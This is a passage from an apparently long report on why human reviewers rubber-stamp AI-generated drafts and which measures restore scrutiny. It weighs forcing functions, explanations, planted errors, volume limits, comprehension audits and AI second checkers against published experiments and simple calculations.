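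| He and colleagues, code review | Author and month when comparing labels | Nothing at random, but load doubled | None for certain, though it points to load |
| ProPublica, insurance denials | Nothing | Nothing | None for certain, though it points to the process |

The teacher study best isolates the effect of the AI label, but it didn't vary workload. The prescribing experiment varied workload but not the stated source.

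At the company that doubled its output, silent approvals rose with the workload, but reviewers gave AI-labelled changes no less attention than others. That pattern fits a workload effect better than special trust in AI-labelled changes, although neither the workload nor the label was randomly assigned.

A company in that position could run the crossed design on its own review queue. For a month, it could give a randomly chosen group of reviewers half as many pull requests as the rest, hide the AI label on a random half of the changes, and plant a few harmless bugs that engineers would remove before release. If nearly all the code comes from AI, reviewers would probably guess the source of an unlabelled change, so the company would learn more about the effect of workload than about trust in AI.

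## Changes to the review screen and process meant to restore scrutiny

The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Reviewers who trust the AI too much may need something that makes them think before they accept a draft. Those who have an hour to read a hundred drafts need fewer drafts or more time, and an extra step on the screen would only slow them down. Researchers have rarely tested these remedies on professionals approving AI drafts, so much of the evidence comes from other tasks.

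### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a screen feature that makes people think about a task before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

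In the first version, participants made their own choice and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The table compares these versions with one that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
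| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions helped people resist wrong suggestions but didn't improve accuracy over all the questions. On the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function scored 19 points higher than those who saw the AI's answer immediately, though people without AI still did much better. When the AI was right, the totals imply that people with a forcing function chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the answer immediately. The three versions of the forcing function didn't differ significantly, and participants found them more complex to use.

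When the product is a document, deciding first also takes up the time the AI's draft was supposed to save, because the physician has to write her own reply before opening it. She could instead note the most dangerous possible diagnosis before the draft appears, which takes a few seconds and might have helped with the child with ketoacidosis. That idea still needs testing, since the radiographers who gave their own answers first still became less accurate when the AI was wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. Asking physicians to decide first may therefore protect them from bad advice partly by making them less open to advice in general, including when it is good.

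Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, ran a test closer to the review of AI drafts. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another about what would happen if a key step changed, and a third about both. A control group answered no questions.

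The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that asked its reviewers which version to adopt might choose the less effective one. Questions about a plan can't reveal every kind of error. They might lead a physician to notice that the AI had assumed a stomach virus, but probably not that it had misspelled a drug.

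Results from online workers may not carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments that found automation bias used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the tasks and had reason to finish as many as possible. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work. A forcing function might help online workers mainly by making them put in effort that a professional would put in anyway.

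### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An AI can explain its answer to help a reviewer spot mistakes. Early experiments found that explanations often didn't help, and some researchers concluded that an explanation simply makes an AI seem more competent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. In the earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an explanation of the answer to a reading question can take as long as reading the passage.

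In five studies, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more effort, they followed wrong answers less often if they had one. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

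Mazes are a favourable case because someone can quickly trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. There is no equally quick way to find out whether a medical reply has left out a diagnosis.

To test explanations on professionals, Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's own mistakes.

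| Output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

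Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. Their figures only partly support that explanation. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, 94% followed it if the reasoning was faulty and 91% if the reasoning was sound, so they don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely.

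Some of the gain also came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. That restriction excludes many of the cases where the output could have mattered most. Each radiologist in the reasoning group saw only four wrong diagnoses.

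The warning about lists is stronger. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of possible diagnoses may stop doctors from considering anything that isn't on it, even though it seems to encourage thought. The cases could still explain part of the difference, because GPT-4 listed a wrong diagnosis first in more of them.

### Links, highlights and warnings

Linking each claim in a draft to its source should help, as an easy explanation does, by making checking quicker. In Lijo's model, if links halved the time it takes to find an error, the best checking time at a 10% draft error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the escaped-error rate would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%. Most other measures improve checking by making it slower.

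This is only a calculation. Real reviewers may not use the links, or may open the right source and still miss the error, as many students did in the prescribing experiment. Links from claims to sources also can't show what a draft has left out. To expose omissions, the screen should link each symptom in the patient's message to the sentence that deals with it, so that a symptom without a link stands out. Researchers could test this by planting omissions in drafts and adding these links for half of the reviewers.

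Highlighting uncertain passages is meant to direct reviewers' limited time to likely errors. The best evidence from professionals is the earlier trial, in which AI-trained physicians scored higher if they saw a warning about the likely accuracy of each recommendation. The fact-checkers who saw a separate probability for each statement also spent more time on the uncertain ones.

Highlights can mislead when they fall on the wrong passages. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, some of the fictitious AI-detection reports also highlighted four sentences of the student's paper in red and suggested reviewing them. The sentences were conventional but contained no obvious errors. When the report put AI content at 87%, the highlighting lowered the average mark from 61 to 52 out of 100. When the report put it at 7%, the highlighting made no significant difference. The highlighting thus seems to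 have reinforced a suspicion the teachers already had, without giving them any evidence of a fault.

The opposite danger is that reviewers neglect whatever isn't highlighted, as the breast-screening readers did with cancers that the AI hadn't marked. If the highlighted passages contain 60% of the errors, a reviewer who reads only those passages will miss at least 40%. Before relying on highlights, a company would need to know what share of the errors in its own drafts falls in the highlighted passages.

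General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" are the easiest measure to add and probably the weakest. They give a reviewer no indication of where to look, and the same words appear above every draft. More specific information works better. Students in the NASA experiments followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the two types of error, and people selecting job applicants checked more after reading about the system's possible errors.

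Telling people that an AI wrote a text may only change how much they like it. Hazra and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred identical texts when the label named a human author. A reviewer could think less of a draft because of its AI label and still miss a factual error in it.

### Planting known errors in ordinary work

Airports use *threat image projection* to keep screeners alert for weapons that almost never appear. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that it was a test and checks the real image again. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message showing what she missed.

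This means screeners see targets more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The earlier experiment with newly trained airport screeners supports this expectation. Screeners also learn about misses that would otherwise go unnoticed, and the airport can measure each screener's miss rate during normal work.

An organisation could do the same with AI drafts. Suppose that 1% of drafts contain a real error and the organisation plants errors in another 4%. In 1,000 drafts, reviewers now face 10 real errors and 40 planted ones. If they catch 16 of the planted errors, their miss rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. If they also find four real errors, the organisation can estimate how many there were in total:

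real errors found / share of planted errors caught = 4 / 0.4 = 10.

By this estimate, about six real errors got through. It assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and it is very rough because only four real errors were found. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted ones. The planted set should include rare, dangerous errors as well as common ones, since searchers are especially likely to miss types they rarely see.

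The main drawback of planting errors is the extra review time. By Lijo's formula, reviewers who check as though 5% of drafts were faulty would spend 8.9 minutes on each, compared with 0.8 minutes at the true rate of 1%. Over 1,000 drafts, that adds 134 hours. They would catch about seven more real errors, which saves only 67 hours if each missed error wastes 600 minutes. Planting errors therefore makes most sense where a miss would be a disaster and people have become less careful than the stakes warrant, as may happen when screeners check luggage for bombs.

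Screeners who see more targets are also likely to stop more harmless bags. Reviewers of AI drafts might similarly start to rewrite correct passages or send back sound drafts, so an organisation should count these false alarms along with the errors that reviewers miss.

Planting errors in drafts also carries a risk that airports don't face, because a wrong dose planted in a letter stays there until somebody removes it, whereas the imaginary gun was never in the suitcase. The software would have to hold back every seeded draft and restore the correct text without undoing the reviewer's own edits. That is fairly easy when the reviewer can only approve or reject a draft, but harder when she rewrites half of it.

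### Limits on volume and deep checks of a sample

If reviewers miss errors because they have too much to read, a company could limit the length of each draft, the number of drafts a reviewer may approve in a day, or both. The evidence for limiting length alone is weak, since developers who reviewed large code changes in smaller parts did not find more defects.

A daily limit on drafts per reviewer helps only if the remaining drafts go to someone else or wait. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for 24 drafts, 10% of the drafts contain an error, and an error takes five minutes to find on average. She can spend five minutes on each draft, or spend the full 12.3 minutes on about ten and approve the rest unread.

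| | Errors in 24 drafts | Expected to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on every draft | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Full check of about ten, none of the rest | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Spreading the time thinly across drafts works better here because the first few minutes with each one are the most productive. Concentrating on fewer drafts could work better if it takes ten minutes just to understand what a draft is about. It could also work better if the reviewer can tell in advance which drafts are risky, which is the idea behind Meta's system for approving low-risk code changes.

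Thoroughly rechecking a random sample of approved drafts is more useful for measuring errors than for fixing them. A company that rechecks 50 drafts a month can estimate how many errors get through and whether the number is rising. This takes much less work than checking every draft thoroughly, but it doesn't fix errors in drafts outside the sample. The estimate is fair only if the sample is random, because reviewers who choose which drafts to submit will tend to choose the ones they remember reading.

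### Testing whether a person understands what they approved

A recheck can show that a draft is correct without showing whether its reviewer understood it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing that understanding directly at companies that develop the most advanced AI and use it to write much of their research code.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting at short notice, so that the contributors had no time to catch up on the work. For perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to produce answers. They would need to understand the design, the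 software and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They wouldn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does when nobody in the field can.

The auditors would grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the contributors had closed the gap. Individuals would face no punishment, since fear of blame would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

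If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. But finding a failure is weak evidence of how common failures are, since one failure in 17 audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 30%.

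Nobody has yet run a trial of these audits, and the paper describes its grading rules as immature. It suggests outside oversight and rules against conflicts of interest because auditors who depend on a company for access or income might be too lenient. It also predicts that audits will make staff check more, citing Mosier and Skitka's research, but the results for professional pilots make that benefit uncertain.

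A pass also requires only that at least one contributor can explain each important aspect. That is sensible for a large team, but it wouldn't show that the person who approved a particular change had understood it. An organisation could hold a much shorter version for an accountable reviewer. For example, a colleague might pick a reply that a physician approved the day before and ask what she thought was wrong with the patient and what she had ruled out. This would reveal a reviewer like Tom, who never opened the tax returns he approved. It might not help Ines, who read every return, because people can understand a document and still overlook a mistake in it.

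### AI as a second checker

An AI checker can read every draft in full without getting tired. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. Some errors changed the text, and others removed important information. He made the errors subtler after a first set was too easy for the models.

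The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, while different models often caught different errors, so a company that wants a second opinion should probably use a different model. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, nothing prompted the systems to check whether the researchers had reported everything they measured. Omissions also made the most dangerous patient messages hard for physicians to correct, so people and AI checkers may both have trouble noticing what is missing.

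Litvak didn't measure false positives, which is the benchmark's largest gap. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and found about seven planted errors in each. Some of its other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, and others may be wrong. The 11 systems he lists together made about 3,640 comments, so catching 93 errors means sorting through around 364 comments per paper, including duplicates. A language model judged which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its judgements by hand.

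Newer models have done even better on the flawed papers from the 2008 *BMJ* test. Geekweek reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California ran 15 language models on them. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers, and even the weakest model found more than half. Because the old papers might have been in the models' training data, the team also planted errors in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, where the best result was 99%. The comparison with the human reviewers is partly unfair, because they had less reason to continue after finding a fatal flaw and the models were trained on research standards that weren't yet common in 2008.

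In papers without planted errors, the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases. If these rates applied to whole drafts and 5% of 1,000 drafts were faulty, a checker that caught 96% of the faulty ones would correctly flag 48 drafts and wrongly flag between 133 and 276. About one in seven to one in four flagged drafts would contain an error, and reviewers might start to dismiss the warnings. Some of the faults reported in papers without planted errors may have been real, since the models also found conclusions in published papers that the results didn't adequately support.

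Errors that researchers plant may also be easier to find than the ones people and AI systems make. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested older models on 83 published papers with real errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction, and none found more than about 21% of the errors. More recently, *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes identified in published AI papers, which suggests that AI can help fix errors as well as detect them. It doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed.

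People who use AI checkers often find them helpful. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that, in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to a large AI conference in 2026, 35% said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that former journal editors who compared human and AI reviews of the same papers preferred the AI review 87% of the time. But the editors judged only ten pairs of reviews, and a review, like the consultants' recommendations, can read well and still be wrong.

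A checker could make things worse if the reviewer relies on it too much. The table shows how many of 100 faulty drafts would get past a reviewer who misses 50 on her own. It assumes that she fixes whatever the checker finds and that the errors it misses are no harder for her to catch than the others.

| | Checker catches 71% | Checker catches 21% |
|---|---|---|
| She still catches half of the rest | about 15 | about 40 |
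| She stops checking | 29 | 79 |

A good checker reduces errors even if the reviewer stops reading, but a poor one that the reviewer trusts completely leads to more errors than no checker. A company can't tell which kind it has from a benchmark on psychology papers. It would have to plant errors in its own drafts and measure how often the reviewer and checker together miss them.

The order of the two checks may matter as well. If the reviewer submits her corrections before the checker's comments appear, she can't use a clean report as a reason not to read. But she would spend time on errors that the checker could have found. Researchers could compare the two orders in a randomised trial, with the same planted errors and total time.

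### Which cause each measure addresses

Most measures against excessive trust take time, so they can make matters worse for reviewers who are already overloaded. Measures that make checking easier are safer when the cause of rubber-stamping is unknown, because they also save time.

| Measure | Cause it mainly addresses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or waiting for the AI | Trust | Randomised test on online workers, with no overall gain |
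| Questions about the AI's assumptions | Trust | Randomised test on AI-assisted writing |
| Accuracy warning for each recommendation | Trust | Randomised trial with physicians |
| Explanations | Difficulty of checking | Randomised tests with mazes and with radiologists |
| Links from claims to sources | Difficulty of checking | Calculation from a model |
| Planted errors | Trust, and the rarity of errors | Experiment with airport screeners, but not with AI drafts |
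| Limits on volume | Load | Calculation from a model |
| Comprehension audits | Trust, and approval without reading | Proposal without a pilot |
| AI as a second checker | Load and difficulty of checking | Planted errors in research papers, without a human approving the result |

The table leaves out random deep checks because they measure the problem but don't address its causes. A company can use them to find out whether another measure has worked.
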